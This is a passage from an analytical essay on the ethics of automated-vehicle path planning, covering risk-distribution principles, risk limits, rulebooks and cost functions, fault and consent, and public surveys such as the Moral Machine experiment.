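Dividing by the number of road users also makes each person's risk count less when more people are present. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 6 and the vehicle's occupants have none. If nobody else is present, the average is 3. If ten pedestrians are nearby, in no danger, the average falls to 0.5, and the average difference falls from 6 to 1. The cyclist is in the same danger, but her risk counts a sixth as much in these two terms. Since the planner weighs risk against lost time and discomfort, ten bystanders could make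 it more likely to pass her closely. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the division so that the balance between principles would not change with the number of people, but it makes the balance between safety and speed depend on that number.

### A limit on individual risk

Goodall expects automated vehicles to need a combination of ethical theories, and cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on radiation protection as a precedent. In radiation protection, an activity that exposes people must be justified, its total exposure should be as low as reasonable, and no individual may receive more than a set dose. The dose limit protects each person even when exceeding it would reduce total exposure.

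Geisslinger and colleagues include a similar limit, the maximum acceptable risk. In the three-path example, a limit of 6 would exclude path A, and B has the lower total of the two remaining paths. In their own example, a vehicle must stay behind some cyclists because overtaking would raise somebody's risk above the limit. They point out that speed limits and minimum distances already reflect decisions about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for mobility.

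The planner sorts paths into four levels of validity and must choose from the highest level available. If every path exceeds the limit, it still chooses one, but compares them only by their risk cost and ignores comfort and lost time. This makes sense in an emergency, when a strict limit could leave the vehicle with no path to take.

For the vehicle's own occupants, the planner combines the risks of colliding with different road users before checking them against the limit. It can't do the same for other people, because it lacks enough information about the dangers they face from one another. The limit also doesn't account for earlier risk, so fifty automated vehicles could pass the same cyclist in one morning, each imposing a risk just below the limit. A radiation worker's dose limit, by contrast, covers exposure over a period such as a year.

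Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the limit. They suggest the present risk from human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand that machines be considerably safer.

### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues took their 2,000 test scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They gave the principles equal weight. They also ran a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

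Considering risk made every group safer. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner lowered the estimated risks for pedestrians and cyclists while leaving its own passengers with about the same risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore the most risk because a collision injures them more severely.

In his dissertation, Geisslinger also tested the average, equality and worst-harm principles separately. The worst-harm principle, which he presents as a way of prioritising the worst-off, produced the highest individual risks, including some above 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists. This is probably because it ignores how likely each harm is, so it can favour a large chance of a moderate injury over a tiny chance of a severe one. The equality principle seemed to contribute most to moving risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated vehicle. This is some reason to include it despite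 path C, since the options that equalise risk in real traffic may often protect the cyclist.

The vehicle also has less freedom to divide risk than the three-path example suggests. Geisslinger notes that slowing down to protect a pedestrian may reduce the danger to everyone else nearby. In such cases, all the principles lead to the same action.

The risk limit reduced the total harm in the simulated crashes but hardly affected how it was divided among the groups. Without a limit, the harm added up to 15.21, on a scale where 1 is the greatest harm one person can suffer. It fell to 14.13 with a limit of 0.001, 13.32 with 0.0001 and 12.00 with 0.00001, but rose to 12.73 with the strictest limit, 0.000001.

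Geisslinger attributes the unexpected rise in harm under stricter safety limits to the other road users in CommonRoad, who follow fixed paths and never react to the automated vehicle. In reality, a driver behind a slowing vehicle would usually brake, but in the simulation the car behind may run into it. Slowing down is therefore less useful in the simulation, and the vehicle's average speed rose slightly as the limit became stricter. The fixed paths also made the automated vehicle solely responsible for avoiding collisions, so the researchers could not test the responsibility term.

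Many of the scenarios are also much more dangerous than ordinary driving. The winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36 and 50 per cent of their scenarios. The simulations can show how a principle affects the planner's choices in difficult situations, but not how many people a fleet would injure.

### Do the principles belong together?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it, in a paper titled *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

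The worst-harm term plausibly takes a principle out of context. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the term to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off members of society. Rawls was concerned with the basic institutions that shape people's prospects over a lifetime. A cyclist who faces the worst possible collision during one overtaking manoeuvre may be well off in every other respect, so Rawls's reasons for helping the worst-off do not obviously apply to her.

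The principles can conflict, as the three paths show. Conflict alone doesn't make them useless, since people also have to balance fairness against the total good they can do. But a designer who resolves the conflict with weights needs a reason for choosing those weights. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), reports a similar criticism of such planners, that it is unclear how their designers select principles and resolve conflicts between them.

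Geisslinger tried to find suitable weights with an online survey based on Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. The 273 participants answered nine questions without knowing which road user they would be. He excluded those who had answered any question in under two seconds, leaving 247. Their answers implied an average weight of 53.5 per cent for minimising average risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-harm principle and 11.7 per cent for equality, the principle that had contributed most to protecting pedestrians and cyclists in simulation.

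Using these weights instead of equal ones can change the vehicle's choice. Suppose the highest individual risk is used as the worst-harm term in the three-path example. The planner then chooses path B with the survey's weights, but with equal weights path C narrowly beats B, although C is worse for everyone.

For 80.6 per cent of participants, some combination of the three principles could account for all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random. This suggests that the principles can be combined to match many people's judgements. But Geisslinger built the questions from these same three principles, so the survey could hardly reveal one he had left out. He asked the 29 people whose answers fitted poorly to explain how they had decided, and none did. The sample was also far from representative, since 80 per cent of participants were male, most were German,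 and he had recruited them largely through LinkedIn.

In his dissertation, Geisslinger defends the planner in more general terms. He says that philosophers tend to seek consistent, final solutions, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a perfect theory before a planner can take risk into account. It doesn't fully answer the charge of inconsistency, because engineers need to know what counts as an improvement, and path C would improve on B by one of the planner's own measures.

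Suryana and colleagues show that equal weights can mislead, because giving each viewpoint the same weight may not give a cyclist the safest treatment. They simulated a vehicle behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking was illegal but there was no oncoming traffic. They scored four options from the viewpoints of a policymaker concerned with staying in the lane, a driver concerned with saving time and a cyclist concerned with safety and comfort. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst, though different weights changed the result. The narrow pass saved the driver time and kept the vehicle closer to its lane than the wider passes did.

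### Risk from other people's point of view

Geisslinger also considered egoism, which minimises only the risk to the automated vehicle, and altruism, which minimises only the risk to others. He rejected both because they depend on knowing which road user is the automated vehicle, contrary to the veil of ignorance. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested both in their February 2026 study, along with a "collective" rule that combines them. Leaving out the weights and the sum over future moments, the three costs are

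Egoistic: J_e = (1/N) ΣR(vehicle, i)

Altruistic: J_a = (1/N) ΣR(i, vehicle)

Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a)/2

N is the number of other road users. R(vehicle, i) is the risk to the automated vehicle from a collision with road user i, and R(i, vehicle) is the risk to road user i from the same collision. The vehicle estimates R(i, vehicle) from that road user's point of view, allowing for how well they can predict the vehicle's movements.

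Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the 2023 planner for treating risk as the same from every point of view. They are right that the planner doesn't consider how predictable the vehicle is to others. But their claim that it also ignores differences in severity seems too strong, because the planner calculates a separate harm for each party from their masses and whether a vehicle body protects them.

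The collective rule doesn't ensure that risk is shared fairly, because minimising the average of J_e and J_a is the same as minimising the sum of the vehicle's risk and everyone else's. In the three-path example, it would choose path A and leave the cyclist with a risk of 7. Its advantage over the ordinary total is a better estimate of the risk to others, who may be in more danger than the vehicle's own sensors indicate.

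The researchers simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 involved T-junctions, 71 involved merging traffic and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic rule and three times each with the altruistic and collective rules. Each of the three runs made a different assumption about whether other road users found the vehicle easy, moderately hard or very hard to predict. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic vehicle went ahead of an approaching car, while the altruistic and collective vehicles stopped to let it pass.

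Compared with the egoistic rule, the collective rule increased the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Those percentages have different baselines, so they alone cannot show that total risk fell. The study measured the total separately, and it was no higher under the collective rule in any comparison. This is partly expected, because the collective planner minimises the same quantity used to compare the results.

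The passengers lost little time. At the T-junctions, the collective vehicle travelled between 51.7 and 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 metres for the egoistic one. In merging traffic, it travelled slightly further than the egoistic vehicle when others could predict it well, and slightly less far when they could not.

The altruistic rule produced the highest total risk. It put the automated vehicle at much greater risk than the collective rule did, without consistently making others much safer. A vehicle therefore does not necessarily protect other people best by ignoring the safety of its own occupants. But the simulation may exaggerate the risk to the vehicle, since the other road users did not react here either. A vehicle that stops to let someone pass is in more danger if the traffic around it never slows down.

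The results also depend on how uncertain other people are about the vehicle. The researchers set this uncertainty by hand at the same level for everyone in a scenario, but a driver with the vehicle in her blind spot would be much less certain about it than a pedestrian facing it. The researchers also had to simplify how speed entered the risk to others, and they expect this made the differences between points of view smaller than they should be.

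Four-fifths of the scenarios were hand-made T-junctions, so the overall figures largely reflect one kind of manoeuvre. The study measured estimated risk rather than injuries, and its results may not carry over to cyclists in narrow streets. The collective rule also gives the same weight to a driver who pulls out illegally as to one who waits her turn.

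## Moral features that a total of harm leaves out

An automated vehicle may pose the same danger to a driver who pulls out illegally and to one who waits her turn. If the vehicle can protect only one of them, most people would want it to protect the one who waited. A planner that only adds up expected harm would rate the two options equally, because it doesn't take into account who broke the rules. Fault is an example of a moral feature, which is a fact about a choice, besides the amount of harm, that affects whether the choice is right.

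Philosophers look for moral features by comparing two choices that have the same expected harm and differ in only one respect. If one choice still seems worse, that difference probably matters morally.

### Seven candidates

It is less clear how much fault should count. A pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk has made a small mistake, and few people would say she deserves to die for it. Fault may therefore be a reason to protect the blameless person when two people are in equal danger, without justifying a much larger harm to the person at fault. A vehicle would also have to judge fault in a fraction of a second, while courts can take months even with video evidence.

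Another candidate is the difference between causing harm and allowing it. Suppose a vehicle swerves to save its passenger from an injury and hits a cyclist. In a second case, a lorry is about to hit the cyclist, and the vehicle could take the impact but stays out of the way. If the injuries at stake are equally bad, the totals are identical. Yet many people think it worse to cause an injury than to allow one, though a consequentialist sees no difference. The distinction is also awkward to apply to software, because a planner scores staying put the same way as any other path.

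Consent can make a risk acceptable. One passenger selects a faster driving style after the company has explained that it slightly raises her chance of injury. Another rides in an identical vehicle with the same setting, but nobody has asked whether he accepts the risk. Although the risk is the same, only the second passenger has grounds for complaint. The argument that anyone who uses a road accepts its ordinary dangers is weak when applied to a child who has no other way to get to school.

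A company may also owe its passengers more than it owes strangers. Suppose a robotaxi can shield one of two people on the pavement from a skidding car. If both are strangers in equal danger, it may shield either, but if one is a passenger it has just dropped off, the company has some reason to protect him first. Its promise to a passenger doesn't entitle it to move danger onto somebody else, just as a bodyguard may step in front of a client but may not pull a bystander into the way.

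The total already partly accounts for vulnerability through the injury curves, but vulnerability may also matter for another reason. Suppose a vehicle can pass close to either a cyclist or a car, and the expected harm is 2 either way. Some people think the cyclist deserves special care because she can do little to protect herself and poses almost no danger to anyone else. Designers who agree should state this reason separately, or they may count her fragility twice.

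Two equally safe manoeuvres can differ in legality. On two roads with equally good visibility, crossing the centre line to pass the same cyclist is legal if the line is broken and illegal if it is double. People rely on traffic rules to predict what others will do, which is a reason to obey them even when a breach looks harmless. But obeying them without exception can be absurd. In an example Goodall borrows from Patrick Lin, a branch blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way. A reasonable driver would cross the double line to get around it, but a vehicle that never broke the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch.

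Lawmakers could add an exception for obstructions, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer can apply. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), accepts an exception only for breaches necessary to avoid a collision. Under that exception, a vehicle could swerve over the line to avoid hitting the cyclist, but it could not cross the line to save time by overtaking her or to get around the branch.

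If two pedestrians face equal expected harm, some facts about them, such as their ages, should not affect which one the vehicle protects. Many people disagree, and Goodall mentions a survey in which respondents valued the lives of older pedestrians less. An engineer who programmed those values into a vehicle would violate the code of ethics of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which bans age discrimination. Excluding age takes some care, because a more accurate severity function may reintroduce it.

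Any list of such features is likely to be incomplete. Suppose the vehicle comes up behind mourners walking slowly after a hearse. It could pass them legally, with plenty of room and practically no danger, but many people would find this disrespectful. None of the seven features covers respect for mourners, so this case is a fair test of any method for building moral features into a machine.

### The duty-to-act case

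Goodall describes a case where several of these features conflict. An automated car has stopped in front of a crosswalk that a pedestrian is using. A distracted human driver approaches from behind at 30 mph without slowing down. The automated car detects him and has room to pull into the next lane. If it moves, he may hit the pedestrian, and even if he notices her, he needs 40 feet to brake to a stop on a dry road. If it stays, it will absorb much of the impact, and its passengers may get hurt instead.

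According to Goodall, a utilitarian car would stay, because whiplash is preferable to a pedestrian's death. He adds that it would stay even if the impact left a passenger paralysed in all four limbs, a choice he expects most people to reject. The second claim assumes that the pedestrian would otherwise certainly die. On the German injury curve, a pedestrian hit at 30 mph has about a 7 per cent chance of dying. If a death scores 100, pulling away has an expected harm of at most 7, counting only deaths. To avoid that harm, a car that minimised expected harm would accept a whiplash injury scored at 1, but not a certain paralysis scored at 70. Goodall's broader objection doesn't depend on these numbers. The calculation leaves out the passengers' innocence, and they may feel entitled to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing.

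A deontologist could argue that the car has a duty to rescue the pedestrian as long as this doesn't put its passengers at too much risk. The passengers' right to protect themselves weighs against this duty. Goodall expects that the most risk they should have to accept is somewhat less than the risk to the pedestrian, but he points out that nobody has defined the limit. An engineer has to set it as a number, even though people can leave it vague.

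It is also unclear whether a car that pulls away would cause the pedestrian's injury or only allow it. The danger comes entirely from the distracted driver, and the car only stops blocking him. Goodall asks about a variant in which the car starts in the next lane and could move across to block him. The possible injuries are the same, but the passengers would have to enter a danger that was not heading for them. Many people would probably expect less of the passengers in this case.

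The answer is much simpler under US common law. The car may leave, because in general nobody has to rescue a stranger. The exceptions are people with a contract to rescue, such as lifeguards, people in a special relationship with the victim, such as parents, people who created the danger, and people whom a specific law requires to help. Anyone who voluntarily starts a rescue must continue it, because others may have held back as a result, so a car that had moved across to shield the pedestrian might not be free to pull away again. These rules apply to people, not products, but Goodall assumes for the sake of argument that courts would treat the car like a reasonable person. Many European and Latin American countries, by contrast, penalise people who fail to help.

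Goodall raises the possibility that the car is empty but doesn't pursue it. If it is empty, the consequentialist case for staying is much stronger, because the only harms from staying would be damage to the cars and any injury to the distracted driver, who has a seat belt and an airbag. The deontological argument also can't rely on the passengers' right to protect themselves. The owner can hardly claim that damage to the car matters more than a pedestrian's life, so the car should stay, and there is also a good case for moving across to block the driver. Blocking him would mean deliberately putting him in a crash, which is easier to justify because he is at fault but still isn't trivial. The common-law answer stays the same, because the law generally doesn't require a rescue even when the rescuer would face no risk.

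### Duties learned from expert cases

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties and that none of them always outweighs the others. His view describes the duty-to-act case well, but an engineer can't use it to determine which duty should prevail. Anderson and Anderson tried to derive the answer from experts' verdicts on particular cases. Goodall describes two of their programs. W.D. draws on Ross and John Rawls, while the medical program MedEthEx learned when to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment.

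An ethicist gives each training case a verdict and a set of whole numbers that show how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. The program then searches for a principle that fits all the verdicts. When a user enters the numbers for a new case, the program reports whether the action is right or wrong and which duties mattered most.

For an automated vehicle, the duties might include preventing harm and obeying the law. Suppose each option is scored on both duties, and ethicists approve of crossing a double line when it scores 2 points higher than staying in lane on preventing harm and 1 point lower on obeying the law. They disapprove when it scores 1 point higher on preventing harm and 2 points lower on obeying the law. The program can infer that a 2-point gain in preventing harm justifies a 1-point loss in obeying the law, but these cases don't settle what to do when the gain and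 the loss are both 1 point. The ethicists never have to state a principle or choose weights, but somebody still has to convert a road scene into scores, and much of the moral judgement may go into that step.

If the program has no duty of respect, passing the mourners gets the same scores as passing a slow tractor. If ethicists approve of passing the tractor but not the mourners, the program has two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, and no principle based on those scores can fit both. This contradiction shows the designers that a duty is missing, but it appears only if somebody includes a funeral among the training cases. GenEth, a later program by Anderson and Anderson, lets ethicists add features and duties as they enter cases, so they could add respect at that point. No ethicist is available to do this when a vehicle first encounters a funeral on the road.

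### Constraints and costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the mathematics that engineers already use to steer vehicles. In optimal control, a computer searches for the commands that minimise a cost. A simple cost for steering is

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the vehicle's distance from its desired path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. A larger C₂ makes the vehicle steer more gently but follow the path less closely. Engineers can add costs for danger, delay or breaking a traffic rule. Gerdes and Thornton compare this method to consequentialism because enough of one cost can outweigh any other.

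Some researchers compare constraints on a vehicle's path to deontological rules. An engineer could imitate a constraint by giving a collision a million times the penalty of a sharp turn, but such extreme weights can make the calculation unstable and the steering erratic. It is better to exclude every path that ends in a collision, even if the remaining paths are abrupt. Because sometimes no path satisfies all the constraints, engineers often use soft constraints, which hold as long as some path satisfies them all and otherwise become very large penalties. The designer supplies a desired path, weights and limits, and the computer calculates commands for steering, braking and acceleration.

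Suppose a cyclist is riding at 5 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide, beside a double line, with no oncoming traffic and a speed limit of 30 km/h. She takes up the metre nearest the kerb, and the vehicle behind her is 1.9 metres wide. It can pass inside the lane with a gap of 0.6 metres, or cross the line by 0.9 metres and leave a gap of 1.5 metres. It can also stay behind her, which delays its passengers by a minute for every 100 metres.

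If the designer makes both the line and the 1.5-metre gap constraints, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist. The same happens if the constraints are soft, because following her satisfies both, so they never turn into costs. If crossing the line is a cost equal to a minute's delay, the vehicle overtakes whenever it would otherwise follow her for more than 100 metres. The worst combination for the cyclist is a constraint on the line and a cost on the gap. After enough delay, the vehicle obeys the law but endangers her by passing with only 60 centimetres to spare.

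Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, also included in the handbook *Autonomes Fahren*, show similar effects on a two-lane road. With a low weight on the lane divider, the car passes on the left. If the next lane is too hazardous, the car can use the shoulder when that is safe. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) compared such design choices on a real test vehicle that had to pass an obstruction on a road with a double yellow line.

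Gerdes and Thornton suggest that the weights could also reflect a vehicle's role. A taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might keep further away from pedestrians. But neither vehicle would stay back behind the mourners unless an engineer had added a penalty or a constraint for them. The planner would find a path with a low total penalty that broke no constraints, and its output would not show that anything was missing.

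### Rules in order of priority

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights can rank rules instead. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed limit might be the time spent above it, and the score for harm might be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

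Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. When the designer has ranked every rule, the vehicle compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next one only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. It can always choose, even when every outcome is terrible, because some are less bad than others. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which applies rulebooks to vehicle control, explains that two rules can also have equal rank or no defined order. Censi and colleagues welcome leaving some rules unordered, since this lets developers settle details that don't matter to anyone else.

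The designer might use three rules for the cyclist beside the double line, covering the gap, the line and delay. The table shows how far each path breaks each rule over 100 metres.

| Path | Shortfall from a 1.5 m gap | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Pass inside the lane | 0.9 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |

Each path breaks exactly one rule, so the vehicle breaks whichever rule ranks last. It waits behind the obstacle if avoiding delay ranks last, crosses the line if lane-keeping ranks last, and squeezes past if clearance ranks last. Censi and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two rulebooks for passing a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the order was reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close.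 Both rulebooks ranked getting past the obstacle above the other rules, so waiting behind it was never the preferred choice.

A strict ranking of rules ignores how much each rule is broken. If staying inside the line ranks above avoiding delay, the vehicle will follow the cyclist for ten kilometres rather than put one wheel over the line for a second. Designers can give two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, but then they need an exchange rate between the two, as in a cost function.

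Rulebooks can also represent fault. In another test, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead and moving slowly towards the automated vehicle, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The automated vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the automated vehicle swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse, the automated vehicle stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, which was a faster collision but not its fault. Unless a rule about injuries ranks above the collision rules, the planner would make the same choice however severe the blameless collision was.

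Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A designer could add a rule about respecting funeral processions, but Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve existing priorities only if it ranks below all the others. Ranked last, the funeral rule could only break ties, and the vehicle would overtake a procession to save a second. To give the rule more weight, the designer has to rank it higher and check every choice that might change.

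### How people judge ordinary driving

Designers could draw on people's moral judgements when setting weights and priorities. Dubljević and colleagues model these judgements with three components: the agent (the driver's character and intentions), the deed (whether the driver follows the rules) and the consequence (what happens). These correspond roughly to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism.

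*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories about everyday driving. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other story, a man takes his mother's cat to the vet. Each story had eight versions, which varied the driver's character, the driver's action and the outcome. Participants rated the acceptability of the driver's conduct on a scale from 1 to 10.

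All three components affected the ratings. Obeying the rule explained about 10 per cent of the variation, good character 5 per cent and a good outcome 4 per cent. The participants' preferred moral theory made no detectable difference, though the researchers classed only 37 of them as deontologists. The result also depended heavily on one story, since the model explained about half of the variation in ratings for the school run story and only 8 per cent for the cat story. Dubljević nevertheless concluded from the agreement among philosophers that "we can generalize the findings", as quoted in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*.

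The team's next experiments make this look premature. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed slightly adapted versions of the same stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read them as text, and the others watched computer-generated videos. In addition, 146 students sat inside a 360-degree projection and each rated 15 scenes from five stories. The table shows how many points each component added to the ratings on average. For the students, it uses their personal ratings rather than their ratings of what society would accept.

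| Participants and format | Good character | Rule obeyed | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, text | +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| 231 ethicists, text | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
| 226 ethicists, video | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| 146 students, immersive | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers higher for breaking a rule, the opposite of the earlier result with nearly the same text. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for this reversal, but suggest that readers may have seen the violations as trivial. Ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, and a crash made little difference to their ratings. Across both formats, character had a large effect on the ethicists' ratings, with a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.21, compared with 0.53 for the outcome and 0.07 for the rule. The students' figures were 1.16,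 0.26 and 0.31. Moral theory again made no clear difference.

A designer can't take weights from numbers that change sign when the format changes. The researchers acknowledge that the results may also exaggerate the importance of character, because an abusive parent is such a strong cue. Whether someone mistreats a child at home has little to do with whether she should stop at a yellow light. The stories were also about human drivers, and the participants knew how each trip ended, whereas an automated vehicle has to decide knowing only the risks.

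Pflanzer and colleagues propose that a vehicle could score each component of the model from 0 to 1 and weight it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could show something like good character through smooth braking and courtesy at junctions. The model's broad categories help in the funeral case, because waiting patiently behind mourners is courteous and could count under character without a new component. But someone would still have to specify that overtaking them is rude.

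### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues begin with the people a path affects and ask what reasons each of them has for or against it. Their framework rests on the principle of meaningful human control, which requires a machine's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. It doesn't plan paths but scores those a planner has already produced:

S(T) = B(w) × Σ wᵢ Σ αᵢₖ Fᵢₖ(T)

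F measures from 0 to 1 how well path T satisfies person i's reason k, averaged over the length of the path. α is the importance of that reason to the person, and w is the person's weight. B is a balance function that lowers the score when the weights are unequal.

The scoring functions help explain why the narrow overtake did best in the simulation when the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist had equal weights. The policymaker's score falls as the vehicle moves further over the line, while the driver's falls once she has followed the cyclist for longer than she is willing to. Both scores decline exponentially with the same constant, 0.2, but one depends on distance and the other on time. If the units are metres and seconds, a metre over the line leaves the policymaker with a score of 0.82, while waiting ten seconds too long leaves the driver with 0.14. The cyclist's score also falls when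 the vehicle stays close behind her for too long. So even when the three people have equal weights, the scoring penalises losing time much more heavily than breaking the law.

The balance function, B, is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the published formula gives about 0.40, although the paper reports 0.487. Either way, B is the same for every path, so it can't change which path scores highest as long as everyone's weight is above zero. If anyone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the vehicle has no basis for choosing.

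The framework is more useful for inspecting decisions. An investigator who knows the path a vehicle took can work out which weights would have favoured it, without access to the manufacturer's source code. If a path past the funeral procession scored well, the investigator could ask how much weight the mourners had received. The formula can include respect as one of the mourners' reasons. But if the designers had not listed the mourners among the people affected, B could still equal 1, because it measures only the balance among the people listed.

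## Who decides what the vehicle should value

Somebody has to decide whether the mourners count, and how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's time. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, name three groups that might decide: the consumers who buy the vehicles, the manufacturers who program them and the governments that regulate both. A child on a bicycle belongs to none of these groups, but surveys of the general public can at least include people who will never own such a vehicle.

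### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants read about automated vehicles that could not avoid killing someone. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for the vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

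The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. Participants who imagined riding with a family member rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy each of two vehicles. The median was 50 for a vehicle that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for one that would minimise deaths. In a separate survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's vehicles, but only 33 as something to buy.

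This is a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all vehicles minimised deaths, but each buyer gains by choosing one that protects its occupants. Governments sometimes solve such problems by law, as when they require vaccinations before children start school. Participants disliked that solution for automated vehicles. They rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 59 out of 100 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths, and 21 with such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents, because it could delay the move to safer vehicles.

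Some invented figures show how little delay this would take. Say human drivers in a region kill 1,000 people a year. If everybody switched to automated vehicles that put passengers first, 200 people would die, and if everybody switched to vehicles that minimise deaths, 190 would. When a law requires the second design and a share s of drivers switches, the yearly deaths are

1,000(1 − s) + 190s = 1,000 − 810s

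This is below 200 only if s is above 98.8 per cent. If everybody would have switched without the law, the law does more harm than good once it deters about one driver in 80 from switching.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that people will do what they said they would do. Participants in 2015 rated a product that none of them could buy, just after reading about how it might kill them. Robotaxi passengers today don't buy the vehicle, and few can know how it weighs their safety against a cyclist's. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves describe the gap as public feeling at the very start of a new issue, and say that this feeling may not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also advises against drawing early conclusions from surveys like these.

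People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a virtual car on a mountain road, where they could either run over a group of figures or drive off a cliff. About half consistently chose the cliff to save just one figure, far more than the 23 per cent who approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. The two results are hard to compare because giving up one's own life is different from approving of software that takes a passenger's, and the participants in the virtual car were in no real danger.

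### The Moral Machine

The largest survey on the subject was an online game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw 13 unavoidable crashes in a session. In each one, the vehicle would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred.

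The scenarios varied nine factors. Six were the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The others were whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether saving a group required the vehicle to swerve. Because these factors varied in combination across millions of decisions, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

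"The Moral Machine Experiment" expressed each preference as a difference in the probability of survival. For age the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. Only one group survives each crash, so visitors to its website saved the younger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas that set young against old. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Visitors also favoured women and people of higher status, though less strongly.

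The experiment offers designers little help in choosing between people inside and outside the vehicle. Visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians, but Awad and colleagues consider this preference too weak to be fully relevant to policy. An engineer cannot work out from the experiment's 40 million decisions how far the vehicle should move from the cyclist towards the lorry.

Preferences also differed between countries. The researchers compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. If manufacturers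 followed local opinion, vehicles could give these pedestrians less protection in some countries than in others.

### What the clicks can justify

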